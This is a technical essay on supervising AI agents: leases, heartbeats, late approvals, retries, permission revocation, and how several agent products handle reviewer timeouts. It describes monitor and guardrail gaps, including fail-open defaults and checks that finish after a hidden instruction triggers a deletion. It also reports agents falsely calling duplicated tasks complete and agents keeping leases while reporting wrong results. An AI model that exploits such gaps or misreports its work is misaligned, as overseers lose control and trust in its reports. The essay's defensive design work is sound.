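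In *Nexus* (Nexilume Research, 2026), a platform for running agents on distributed machines, a lease covers the entry a router uses to find an agent's service. The researchers registered entries with five-second leases and looked each one up every half second for 12 seconds. With renewal every two seconds, all 240 lookups succeeded. Without renewal, 100 of 240 succeeded, and each entry disappeared 5.0 to 5.3 seconds after registration.

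A separate experiment called the services themselves, which this test did not do. Calls failed once a route had expired, even though the services behind it were still running. A lease on a route keeps new work from reaching an agent but doesn't stop the work it is already doing.

*Nexus* also shows that renewal alone isn't enough after the granting side restarts. Restarting the router software erased its entries, and clients that only tried to renew did not recover during the 30 seconds of observation. Clients that registered again when the router no longer had their entries recovered in all six trials.

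In *AI-Paging*, Chraiti and Saimler (2026) use leases to control which copy of an AI service receives a user's traffic. When the service moves, the network obtains a lease for the new copy before releasing the old one, so both leases are briefly valid. This overlap avoids interruptions and is fine for a service that answers questions, but it would create the conflict that fencing tokens are meant to prevent if two agents were writing to the same records.

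### What a renewal should prove

If the supervisor renews a lease whenever a heartbeat arrives, the lease protects only against lost contact. An agent that is doing the wrong thing and still sending heartbeats keeps its permission indefinitely.

In one example from Metere's experiments, 16 agents running on a small model each had to simulate a fluid and report its pressure. All of them kept their leases throughout, but only five reported a pressure within 1% of the value in their own simulation's log. The system renews a lease if a hardware device reports no tampering, whether or not the agent's results are right.

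Heartbeats from the agent's main loop let the lease lapse when the agent is stuck, but also during a long, healthy step. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* lets a heartbeat include a short code for what the agent is waiting for, such as a model call, a tool call or input. The surrounding software could send these heartbeats during a long step, and the supervisor could renew the lease for a limited number of them. After that, the supervisor should require evidence of progress. In the migration, it might renew the lease only while the number of copied records is rising, or while the agent reports a model call that began less than ten minutes ago.

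### How long a lease should last

A short lease ends an unreachable agent's permission sooner but interrupts healthy agents more often. Suppose an agent tries to renew its lease every 25 seconds, and the network independently loses 1% of messages in each direction. About 2% of renewal attempts then fail because either the heartbeat or the reply is lost.

| Lease | Failed renewals in a row that interrupt a healthy agent | Needless interruptions per agent | Longest an agent can keep its permission after its last successful heartbeat |
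|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1 | 67 a day | 30 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 2 | 1.3 a day | 1 minute |
| 2 minutes | 4 | 1 in five years | 2 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 11 | Practically none | 5 minutes |

Real losses come in bursts, so the last two figures in the third column are far too optimistic.

Renewals can also fail because too many agents renew at once. In Metere's system, any change of membership or rules cancels all leases, so every agent has to renew immediately. Once, about 28 processes shared a hardware device that could sign only 20 messages a second, and eight of them paused for about a second although nothing was wrong. A supervisor should spread renewals over time when it can.

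The length of the lease also determines how soon a replacement can start. In *Nexus*, a task normally took seven or eight seconds. When the researchers killed the process running it, the task took 108 seconds, because the system waited for a 90-second lease to run out and then for its next maintenance check. Forcibly terminating the old process would shorten that wait where the supervisor can confirm that the process has stopped.

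Gray and Cheriton's measurements supported short leases. With a ten-second lease, keeping copies up to date took a tenth of the traffic it would take if workstations checked with the server at every use, and the server's total load was less than 5% higher than with leases that never expired. A workstation whose lease expired only had to ask the server again, but an agent interrupted this way may have to repeat a long step. If the agent controls something that can't safely stop, the end of the lease must trigger a local rule for reaching a safe state.

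No practical lease is short enough to protect against a single irreversible command, which an agent can send within seconds of a renewal.

Gray and Cheriton let the server choose a different term for each file, down to zero for files that many workstations change. With a term of zero, the workstation has to check with the server every time. The supervisor of the migration could do the same with permissions. A two-minute lease is reasonable for copying records, since a replacement can repeat any batch that the first agent left unfinished. Deleting the old copy should have a term of zero, so that the agent needs a separate approval for it. The approval should have an expiry time that the database checks. Otherwise a deletion that a reviewer approved on Monday could go through on Thursday, after someone has found that the new copy is incomplete.

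## What to do with a message that arrives too late

Suppose the supervisor of the migration gives up on agent A at minute 14 and has a replacement, agent B, copy the records into a separate database. The company carelessly allows its agents to delete the old copy without asking. At minute 16, the supervisor receives A's report that it has deleted the old copy.

A may have deleted the old copy at minute 13 or a second before it sent the message, and the new copy may not have been complete by then. B may now be reading from an empty database. The supervisor should pause B at once, since it can undo a pause. It should then check whether the old copy is gone and whether A's new copy matches the record counts and checksums saved before the migration. If it matches, the migration is finished. If it doesn't, B's half-finished copy may contain records that exist nowhere else, so nobody should delete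 it yet. If B had begun by emptying A's new copy, both copies might now be gone.

When a request times out, the sender still doesn't know what happened to it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) lists five possible outcomes: the service never carried out the request, carried it out, will still carry it out, carried out part of it, or carried it out twice. Longer jobs can also stop halfway. *AI Agents Are Just Distributed Systems Now* (Munaf, 2026) describes a workflow that updates a support ticket, emails the customer and then fails to update the customer database. Treating the whole workflow as failed and running it again would email the customer twice.

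### Late signs of life and late results

When a late heartbeat arrives from A, the supervisor should stop suspecting that A has crashed, but it should not give A its permissions back. The heartbeat shows only that A was running when it sent the message, and the job now belongs to B. If A had copied 95% of the records and B has copied 2%, though, staying with B wastes most of the work. The supervisor can switch back to A, but it first has to stop B and confirm that B has stopped, and then give A a new permission.

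The supervisor needs to check a late result against the present state before accepting it. "All records copied and verified" may have been true at minute 13, but customers may have changed 300 addresses since. The check takes a lot of computation when it means redoing the work, as with a simulation that took a thousand hours of machine time. Checking whether the inputs have changed since A read them takes less. If they haven't, the delay alone is no reason to reject the result.

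Late bad news is different. The supervisor should take reversible precautions, such as pausing B, before it has verified anything.

### Late requests

Suppose A asked at minute 13 for another hour of access to the new database, and the request arrives at minute 16. The supervisor should refuse it and let A ask again. A made the request when B did not exist, and A may have crashed or changed its plan since then.

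To apply this rule, the supervisor must know what a request was based on. *HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a system in which several AI agents control a home's lights, speakers and television. One agent keeps a shared record of everything that happens, with a new version for each change. Every command that changes a device includes the version its sender had read, and needs a short lease tied to that version. If the record has changed since then, the head agent rejects the command, and the sender must read the current state and request a new lease.

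In a live demonstration, Zhan and colleagues restarted an agent and had it repeat a command from before the restart. The system rejected the outdated command in all five trials. It also rejected all five commands with expired or invalid leases, and it rejected no valid commands. The trials are few, but the check is a simple comparison in ordinary software and doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

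The rule can leave an agent asking forever when the state changes faster than the agent can act on it. HearthNet typically took eight seconds to carry out a user's request, so if something relevant changes every five seconds, each new request is out of date on arrival. The same happens if requests lapse after two minutes on a network that takes three minutes to deliver them.

### Late approvals

Suppose A asks in the afternoon for permission to delete the old database, and the reviewer approves the next morning. Overnight, a program that somebody forgot to redirect has written 4,000 new orders to the old database. The new copy was complete when A asked, but now it lacks those orders.

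The database therefore has to check the approval in the same indivisible step as the deletion, as it does with a fencing token. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) says this check must confirm that the approval is still valid, that it is for exactly this action, and that the facts it relied on still hold. Munaf illustrates the second condition with an approval for a $30 refund, which does not authorize a refund of $300.

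The same approval has to meet all the conditions. Suppose a record is now at version 8. One approval is still valid but covers version 7, and a reviewer approved the change for version 8 but then withdrew that approval. If software checks separately whether any approval is valid and whether any approval matches the current version, both checks pass, although no valid approval covers version 8.

Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security notices about approvals in three agent products. In 12 cases, the approval did not cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained usable after something it depended on had changed, such as the script the user had approved. A better model would not always help. In tests with LangChain, a widely used agent framework, an added check refused 28 actions that the unmodified software carried out without valid approval. The model was not called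 between the change and the action, so it could not have detected the change.

Rechecking also blocks actions that would have been harmless. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this on a real database by changing something just before an action took effect. In 1,600 trials per method, the change did not affect whether the action was safe:

| What the database checks | Harmless late actions blocked |
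|---|---|
| Nothing at all has changed | 100% |
| This record has not changed | 80% |
| The conditions for this action still hold | 0% |

All three methods stopped every unsafe action that violated a condition on the designers' list. But checking conditions missed all five hazards the designers had left off the list. For deleting the old copy, the stricter check on the whole record is better, because a needless refusal only requires another approval. For routine copying, checking the conditions is usually enough. The software should also keep the version number itself, because 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write when the check relied on the number the model wrote in its proposal.

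If the supervisor has stopped the agent in the meantime, a late approval should have no effect. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that the software withdraw every open approval request whenever the agent is stopped, so that a click on "approve" an hour later does nothing. The agent also needs an accurate account of what happened. The paper reports that software told the model a withdrawn request was "denied, do not retry", although nobody had denied it.

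### Trying again when the outcome is unknown

B may need to repeat something A was doing. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) considers a retry justified in two situations: the service guarantees that a repeat will have no second effect, or there is proof that the original attempt ended without an effect and cannot have one later.

The obvious way to look for proof is to query the service before retrying. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, propose this procedure:

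1. If the response to an action is unclear, wait briefly and check whether the intended effect exists.
2. If it exists in full, stop. A record that exists but lacks its amount does not count.
3. If it doesn't exist, send the request again.
4. If the check is inconclusive, wait and check again.

When the attempts run out, the procedure returns "failure", even if the last check was inconclusive. "Unknown" would be safer, since whoever reads "failure" may repeat the action.

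#### Why checking is not enough

Li proved that no procedure based only on checking can guarantee that an action happens exactly once if requests can be delayed without limit. Suppose the original request is lost. To finish the job, the agent must send it again at some point, say after ten minutes. Now suppose the original is only slow and takes effect after eleven minutes. Every check in the first ten minutes gives the same result as if the request had been lost, so the agent sends it again and the action happens twice.

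Li tested how often this happens in 25,930 runs with simulated services for payments, email and similar tasks. When only the service's answer was missing, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the original request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56%. Waiting a little didn't help, since the action happened twice in all 123 runs where an agent waited at least a minute before sending the request again.

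Actions went wrong 13% of the time when agents had no way to check them, and about 30% of the time when they did. Agents without a check usually asked a person. A supervisor should therefore distrust a negative result from any check that can't detect requests still in transit.

#### Idempotency keys

An idempotent operation has the same effect whether it runs once or several times. Setting a customer's status to "active" is idempotent, but adding $10 to an account is not. Deleting an old copy of a database by name seems idempotent, but a late repeat will delete any new database that somebody has since created with the same name.

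An idempotency key makes other operations safe to repeat. The caller attaches this unique label to the request and to any retry, and the service carries out the request at most once. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the original answer. A delayed original that arrives after its retry is therefore not carried out a second time.

Li compared services where few actions accepted a key with services where all of them did. For four models together, the action happened twice in these shares of runs:

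| What happened to the request | Few actions accept a key | All actions accept a key |
|---|---|---|
| Service acted, caller saw a timeout | 9% | 4% |
| Service acted, caller saw an error | 21% | 6% |
| Service acted 90 seconds later | 61% | 9% |
| Service carried out half of a batch | 25% | 0% |
| Network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Waiting can replace keys if the longest delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs, and each task took 50 minutes on average. Keys gave the right result in 92% of runs, in under a minute.

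An idempotency key prevents a retry from repeating an action only if the retry has the same key and content as the original and arrives while the service still stores the key. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the guaranteed storage period was 24 hours. An agent retrying after a long weekend would need other proof that the original request had no effect.

#### When a language model decides to retry

Ordinary software can resend an exact copy of a stored request, but a language model writes the request again and may write it differently. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when software returns an agent to a saved point after the agent has made a payment. In all ten trials, the agent paid again with a new reference number, so the bank treated it as a new payment.

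Li's results suggest the same weakness. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. In two runs the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1", and both runs produced a duplicate. When the first attempt had no key, 68% of the 56 retries caused a duplicate.

Small differences in wording can matter too. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and mentioned a second, invalid one. The model reused the valid key in 10 of 40 cases when they called the invalid one a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 when they called it an "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

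The safest remedy is for ordinary software, rather than the model, to create the key, store it with the full request before the first attempt, and send both unchanged on each retry. Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key from the agent, the action, its content and the current time period. This gives a new key if the model rewords the content or the retry falls in the next period, so the software must reuse the stored key rather than recalculate it.

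Retries can also use the same approval twice. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, found that agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs with uncertain outcomes. A single-use token does not prevent a second payment if the system issues a new token for each proposal. They propose a permanent record that ties the user's approval to one action and a fixed number of uses. The software marks a use as taken before it contacts the service, and any retry reuses the same entry and key. This limits how many attempts the system admits, but the service must still recognize the key to prevent a second effect.

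Even careful retry logic can fail if another layer retries without notifying the model. In Li's tests, software that automatically resent timed-out requests cut the share of correct runs from 72% to 50%. A supervisor also can't rely on agents to report duplicates, because in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

#### Confirmed, in-flight and blocked

When an agent fails mid-job, each unfinished step needs its own decision. In HearthNet, the head agent marks a device-controlling agent as unresponsive after two missed heartbeats and uses the shared record to sort that agent's tasks into confirmed, in-flight and blocked. In the migration, batches the supervisor has found in the new database would be confirmed, a batch that A sent without receiving an answer would be in-flight, and the deletion would be blocked until a reviewer approves it.

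HearthNet closes confirmed tasks. It gives an in-flight task to another agent only if that agent is running, has the necessary abilities and can get a new lease. Otherwise the task waits for a later attempt or goes to a person.

These conditions establish that another agent is able and allowed to do the task, but not that repeating it is harmless. Setting a lamp to 60% twice is harmless, but one of HearthNet's agents turns off the television through a phone app, and if the app has a single power button, a second press turns the television back on. An in-flight task should therefore also meet one of Liu and colleagues' two conditions before anyone repeats it.

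### Work that outlives a revocation

Some late messages are instructions that A issued before the supervisor gave up on it. Suppose A has scheduled the deletion of the old copy for minute 30 in the database's own job queue. At minute 14 the supervisor cancels A's task, sees its process exit and revokes its password. All three steps succeed, but the database still deletes the old copy at minute 30 because the queued job no longer needs A or its password.

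A cancellation may not stop the task it names. *Airlock* (2026) notes that under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, published in September, define what the supervisor needs instead. They call a revoked permission quiescent when nothing more can take effect under it and the supervisor can account for everything that was still open. This requires four things:

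1. Nobody can derive new permissions from the old one.
2. Every system where the agent's work could take effect has put up a fence, meaning that it refuses any further action under the old permission.
3. Each of these systems has issued a receipt for every relevant action it accepted before its fence went up.
4. Every task that one system handed to another under the old permission has been accounted for, as accepted, refused or expired.

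The fourth requirement is necessary because two queues can both be empty while a task is moving between them. A helper agent that also works under someone else's valid permission may continue, but only once the system has explicitly moved its work to that permission.

The supervisor gets the answer "quiescent", "not quiescent", or, if evidence is missing, "indeterminate". Quiescence has no deadline, and a timeout never turns "indeterminate" into "quiescent", however long the supervisor waits. A quiescent agent may still be running, and its work may not have been undone.

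Zhu and Wang tested a small implementation in 17 cases, and all came out as expected. In some of them, a worker process had already scheduled an action when the revocation began:

| Measure taken | What happened to the scheduled action |
|---|---|
| Cancellation, which the worker acknowledged | Took effect in both cases |
| Permission retired, but no fence | Took effect |
| Permission retired and fence in place | Refused in both cases |

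The fence also held after a restart and against a process that had loaded its data before the revocation. A separate program checked the records of all 17 cases and rejected 44 altered versions. This is good evidence that the fence makes the difference, but everything ran locally, without any outside service. Many email and payment services offer neither a fence nor a full list of accepted requests. If an agent uses such a service, the answer may stay indeterminate forever, so the supervisor should find out what evidence a service can provide before letting an agent use it.

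### Letting a suspected agent back in

By minute 20 the supervisor may know that A was healthy all along and only had a bad connection. It should still meet several conditions before A works on the migration again:

1. It has accounted for everything A started under the old permission. Where an outcome is still unknown, A gets no task that depends on it.
2. It knows why A was silent. A lost connection says nothing against A's work, but an agent whose work had got worse should first pass a test on harmless tasks, as in *MeshHeal*.
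3. A has read the current state and dropped its old plan. In HearthNet, each incoming message starts a new model call based on the shared record, so a restarted agent doesn't depend on its memory of the conversation.
4. No other agent holds the job. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that an agent returned to an earlier state can conflict with its peers.
5. A receives a new permission. Zhu and Wang never reactivate a retired one, and for good reason: any request still in transit under the old permission would become valid again.

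The third condition is harder to meet for a language model than for an ordinary program. A's context may still contain the sentence "Next step: delete the old copy", and a message about the new situation does not remove it. Restarting A with an empty context and a description of the current state is safer, but it discards whatever A learned about the data but did not write down.

For an agent that loses contact for ten seconds every hour, the whole procedure would disrupt its work more than the interruptions do. If its lease has not run out and nobody else has taken over the job, an ordinary renewal is enough.

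## What agent products do when a check times out

Most companies that use AI agents rely for supervision on a coding agent or framework whose maker has already decided what happens when a reviewer doesn't answer. How well that decision fits the theory depends on whether the software treats a missing verdict differently from a refusal, whether it has a different default for actions that can be undone, and whether anything irreversible can happen before the answer arrives.

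The makers' documentation answers much of this. Few of the pages carry a date, though, and the behaviour changes from version to version.

### Refusing until a verdict comes

New interactive sessions of Claude Code start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In auto mode a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic describes a fixed order of decisions in its guide to permission modes:

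1. The user's own rules allow or forbid some actions immediately.
2. Reads and file edits in the working directory go ahead, except for a list of protected paths and a few other cases.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.

In many sessions, the classifier runs on a server as part of the same request that produces the agent's next step. If the check times out or the response breaks off before the verdict arrives, Claude Code denies the action. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Error reference*, reads, searches and edits in the working directory still work when the classifier fails because they don't require a classifier check.

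The denial can carry a label such as "timed out", and it also indicates to the model whether one retry could help. Claude Code waits before returning some of these denials, so that the agent doesn't retry immediately. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it stops the agent's turn. According to Anthropic's current list of errors, an interactive user then gets a warning and can start again with a new message. An unattended run ends with an error. Before version 2.1.280, Claude Code never stopped the turn for this reason, so an agent could keep sending requests to a reviewer that had stopped working.

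Claude Code counts real refusals separately from timeouts. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, it goes back to asking the user about each action. Separate counts make sense because three refusals suggest that the agent is attempting something it shouldn't, while three timeouts suggest a fault in the reviewer.

OpenAI's Codex confines the agent to a sandbox, which by default lets it write only in the current project and keeps it off the network. If the user turns on Auto-review, a second agent decides on requests to go beyond the sandbox. A review that times out has its own status, and according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

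The agent may not go ahead after a timeout, although that message could suggest that it may. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that "the action still does not run". Codex also blocks the action if the reviewer's session fails or its answer is unreadable.

The wording of the message matters because the model acts on it. After a real denial, Codex instructs the agent not to try to get the same result another way. If a timeout produced the same instruction, the agent might permanently abandon a harmless task. The milder timeout message is safe only because the sandbox keeps blocking the action however the agent interprets the message.

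Codex interrupts the turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Any outcome other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. It is unclear from OpenAI's description whether a timeout counts as such an outcome. If it does, a reviewer that often times out would weaken the limit of three, but the limit of ten would still apply.

#### What the refusals cover

Neither default depends directly on whether someone can undo the action. In the database migration, Claude Code needs a verdict both for a shell command that copies another batch of records and for one that deletes the old copy, so a reviewer outage stops the harmless copying too. An edit in the working directory needs no verdict, even if it overwrites the only copy of a file. If the user has written a rule that allows the migration script, the script runs without review, including any deletion at the end.

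Codex comes closer to the theory. By default, its sandbox gives read-only access to a project's Git folder, which stores earlier versions of the files. Codex also recommends read-only access for folders without version control. So a person can usually recover committed work after a bad edit, but uncommitted changes may be lost.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and got no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. If the reviewer had been down throughout, Codex would have refused all 720, holding back about 100 acceptable actions for every one it should have stopped. That is reasonable if the wait is short and one of the seven would have destroyed data, but harder to justify for actions that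 somebody could easily reverse.

Refusing by default can also block a lot of work for a trivial reason. Before version 2.1.216 of Claude Code, an expired login token made every classifier request fail, so auto mode denied every action that needed a check until Claude Code had a fresh token. Claude Code now refreshes the token and retries once.

#### Verdicts that no longer apply

A verdict can also be out of date by the time it would take effect. If a user switches permission modes while a check is pending, Claude Code discards the verdict if the new mode would not have required the check. If a hook, a small program that users attach to the agent, changes an action after the server has reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the action because the review doesn't cover the changed version. Both rules require an approval to fit the exact action at the moment the approval takes effect.

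Codex also limits user overrides. A user can approve one retry of a recently denied action, but the reviewer still checks the retry and may deny it again.

### Going ahead without a verdict

OpenAI also publishes Guardrails, a library developers can use to screen a model's inputs and outputs. Its *Quickstart* describes two ways to handle a check that fails to run. The default, "Fail-Safe Mode", lets the program continue, which engineers usually call failing open. "Fail-Secure Mode" raises an error instead.

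The value the library returns is a bigger problem than the name. When a check can't run, the library reports that the check raised no alarm, just as it does when the check runs and finds nothing. The program that receives this report can't distinguish the two cases, so it treats an unknown result as fine.

OpenAI's example of a failure is an invalid model name. That error would persist, so every later check would fail too, and the application would seem to work normally while nothing was screening it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing by default avoids this kind of unnoticed gap.

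Continuing after a timeout can be reasonable for a chatbot that only answers questions, because a missing check on an occasional reply may do less harm than an outage. But the same library can attach its detector of malicious instructions to an agent's tool calls, where the same default could let a deletion through unchecked. A developer can change the default with a single option, and should do so for an agent with tools whose actions can't be undone.

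Claude Code also continues when some checks don't complete. Hooks have their own failure setting, and by default a crashed hook doesn't stop the action on most events. When the classifier is unavailable, a subagent's final report still reaches the main agent, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. Delivering it is a good choice because withholding it would hide what the subagent had done, and each of the subagent's actions had already gone through the usual checks.

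### Acting before the verdict

A check that always gives the right answer can still fail to protect anything if the answer comes too late. The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, starts its checks on the user's input at the same time as the agent. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the toolkit's page on these checks, warns that the agent may already have run tools by the time a check flags a problem.

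Suppose a user pastes a document into the request, and somebody has hidden an instruction in it to delete the old database. The check needs four seconds to find the instruction, but the agent sends the deletion after three, so the alarm comes a second too late. The safety of the data depends on which of the two programs is faster, which a sound design has to avoid. A timeout on the check doesn't help, because the deletion happens before the timeout expires.

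The developer can switch the check to a blocking mode, so that the agent starts only after the check finishes. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking mode when starting the agent early is too risky or expensive, and parallel mode when speed matters more. That advice agrees with the theory if "risky" includes every case where the agent can use an irreversible tool. If the agent only looks things up, running the check in parallel wastes some computation at worst.

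Blocking the start is not enough for a long job, because the input check runs once and only for the first agent in a chain. The toolkit also has checks that run before each tool call, which cover functions the developer wrote but not the built-in tools for running shell commands, editing files or operating a computer. A migration agent that deletes the database through the built-in shell would bypass these checks, so the shell needs an approval step instead.

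OpenAI's guide advises developers of cybersecurity agents to fail closed if a review times out or the reviewer is unavailable. It also says that applications built with the toolkit do not automatically get Codex's reviewer. OpenAI offers a coding agent that refuses to act without a verdict, a library that proceeds without one, and a toolkit that may act before one arrives, so developers can't infer one product's default from another's.

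### When a person does not answer

When a tool needs human approval, the Agents SDK stops the run before the tool call and returns its saved state, which the application can store and use to resume the run once somebody has decided. OpenAI's guide describes no timeout. An irreversible action stays blocked for as long as the person is away, which is the right default when waiting is harmless. After a late approval, the application should check the current state before resuming the run.

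Agno, another framework for building agents, also waits indefinitely unless the developer sets a deadline. Agno's *Timeout* lists three things the software can do when a deadline passes: approve the step, skip it or cancel the whole workflow. Agno recommends approval for low-risk output when delays would cause serious problems, skipping for optional steps, and cancellation for steps that must not proceed without review.

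Agno's first example shows how easily a developer can misapply this. An agent drafts an email, and the software approves the draft if nobody responds within five minutes. Approving the draft does no harm by itself, because anyone can still change it, but the next step sends the email, which can't be undone. A developer therefore has to judge the default by everything that follows from it. A second example asks for approval before deploying software to live use, and cancels the deployment if nobody responds within two minutes.

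Skipping a check that times out carries the same danger, because a later step may depend on its result. Suppose one step of the migration compares the two databases and another deletes the old one. If the comparison times out and the workflow skips it, the workflow will delete the old database without having compared the two.

Agno has no background timer. It checks the deadline only when the application resumes the workflow, so a five-minute limit may take effect after five minutes or after three days. This delay is mostly harmless when the timeout cancels an action automatically, but with automatic approval, a forgotten email could go out days later because somebody restarted the application. The documentation doesn't specify whether a rejection that a person enters after the deadline still counts, so developers should test this before relying on it.

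Temporal, a platform for programs that must survive crashes, publishes an example that handles these points better, *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* (last updated on 21 October 2026). In it, a user asks an agent to delete all test data from a production database. The workflow pauses for approval, and if nobody answers within five minutes, it ends without deleting the data. It records the result as a timeout so that nobody mistakes it for a rejection. A crash doesn't change the deadline. An approval counts only if its request number matches the pending request, which prevents a late approval of one request from authorizing another.

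In the example, the agent asks a person only about actions classed as risky and carries out the rest immediately, so a risky action that is misclassified runs without a check. The five-minute limit is also short given how long users take to return to a session, but a developer can lengthen or remove it.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes approvals that can wait for months or years on the company's hosting platform. One of its examples sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24. Reminders and escalation are good uses of a timeout because neither treats a missing reply as approval or refusal.

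Two code examples on the same page wait seven days for approval of an expense. One raises an error if no approval came back, but the basic example omits this check before it processes the expense. If the waiting function returns nothing when time runs out, as the first example implies, the basic version would process an expense that nobody had approved.

The table compares the products. "Undated" means that the page gives no date of its own.

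| Product | Documentation | Is a missing answer distinct from a refusal? | Does the default depend on whether someone can undo the action? | Can something irreversible happen without an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Undated; covers versions up to 2.1.328 | Yes | Only roughly, by the type and location of the action | Yes, if the action skips the check |
| Codex, Auto-review | Undated | Yes | Partly, through protected version history | Yes, inside the sandbox |
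| OpenAI Guardrails library | Undated; the example uses GPT-5, a 2025 model | It looks like a pass | No | Yes, by default |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, input checks | Undated | Not described | No | Yes, by default |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, approvals | Undated | Yes, the run stays paused | The developer chooses which tools need approval | Not through those tools |
| Agno | Undated | Not if the developer chooses automatic approval | The developer chooses for each step | Yes, with automatic approval |
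| Temporal's example | 21 October 2026 | Yes | Partly, since it asks only about risky actions | Yes, if it misjudges the risk |
| Cloudflare's examples | Undated; sample settings from 13 August 2026 | In one of two examples | The developer chooses | Apparently, in the basic example |

### Retries on top of retries

Before an agent reports that it can't reach its model, it usually tries again several times. Claude Code's default limit for a request is ten minutes, and it retries many temporary failures up to ten times. If every attempt ran to its limit, the wait before an error appeared would be

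(1 + 10) × 10 minutes = 110 minutes,

plus the pauses between attempts. Both settings are still current, but 110 minutes is now an outer limit that most users shouldn't reach. Since version 2.1.242, Claude Code has used a separate deadline for a request that gets no response at all. It normally sends such a request once more and then gives up. Neither attempt can last longer than just under ten minutes with the default settings, so the error appears within about 20 minutes. The separate deadline doesn't run on every connection, and an optional setting makes Claude Code keep retrying.

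Even 20 minutes is much longer than a suitable timeout for a heartbeat sent every 30 seconds. The agent has not crashed or become stuck during this time, but a supervisor that receives messages from it only between steps gets nothing. After 20 seconds without data, or 45 on some connections, Claude Code shows the user a notice that it is waiting and a countdown to when it will abandon the attempt. A program that supervises the agent should get the same information.

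The waits multiply when another program retries too. Suppose a scheduler runs the migration agent and restarts it up to twice if it ends with an error. On a connection where the old limit still applies, one unreachable model could then cause 33 requests and five and a half hours of waiting before anyone learns of the failure, even though each layer's retry rule is reasonable by itself. The remedy is to let only one layer retry, or to set a deadline for the whole job and have every layer stop when it passes.

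If the connection breaks after the model has completed a tool call, Claude Code keeps that call, runs it and continues from the result instead of sending a new request, which could make the agent carry out the same action twice. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, may retry a failed attempt once if a repeat is safe. If the agent had already used a tool, OpenClaw reports the failure and leaves somebody to check the current state before trying again. According to its documentation, silence during a turn doesn't establish that the program on the other end has stopped working.

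### What documentation cannot show

A product maker's page describes what the software should do when a check times out, but not how often that happens. Trębacz and colleagues report approval rates and how many dangerous test actions their reviewer caught, but not how often checks timed out. Without that figure, a company can't estimate how much work it would delay by blocking actions whenever a check times out, or how many unchecked actions it would let through by allowing them.

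The pages also can't show which version a company runs, what its developers have changed, or how a model reacts to the message it receives. Anthropic notes that Claude usually retries by itself after a temporary classifier failure, but it would take tests and logs to find out whether it sometimes looks for an action that needs no check instead. Intermediate software adds further uncertainty. For example, a gateway that cuts responses short can remove the classifier's verdicts, and Claude Code will then deny actions that the classifier approved.

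A company can learn some of what its agent does when a check times out by breaking the check on purpose. It can give the agent a harmless action that needs approval, such as deleting a marked test file, and send the approval request to a server that never answers. The file should still be there an hour later. The test should also cover an answer that arrives after the timeout and a check that fails for every agent at once.

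Faults in real use can still differ from those described in the manual. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes one in the *Runbook* for its evaluation software. In a run of about 297,000 model calls, 25% failed. The software recorded 73,455 timeouts but only 37 calls that the provider had refused because of too much traffic. The model had answered the calls that timed out, but the machines that sent them had too little processing power or memory to read the answers in time, and each retry gave them more to do. Three times, this went unnoticed for about ten hours while the gateway recorded the same calls as successful.
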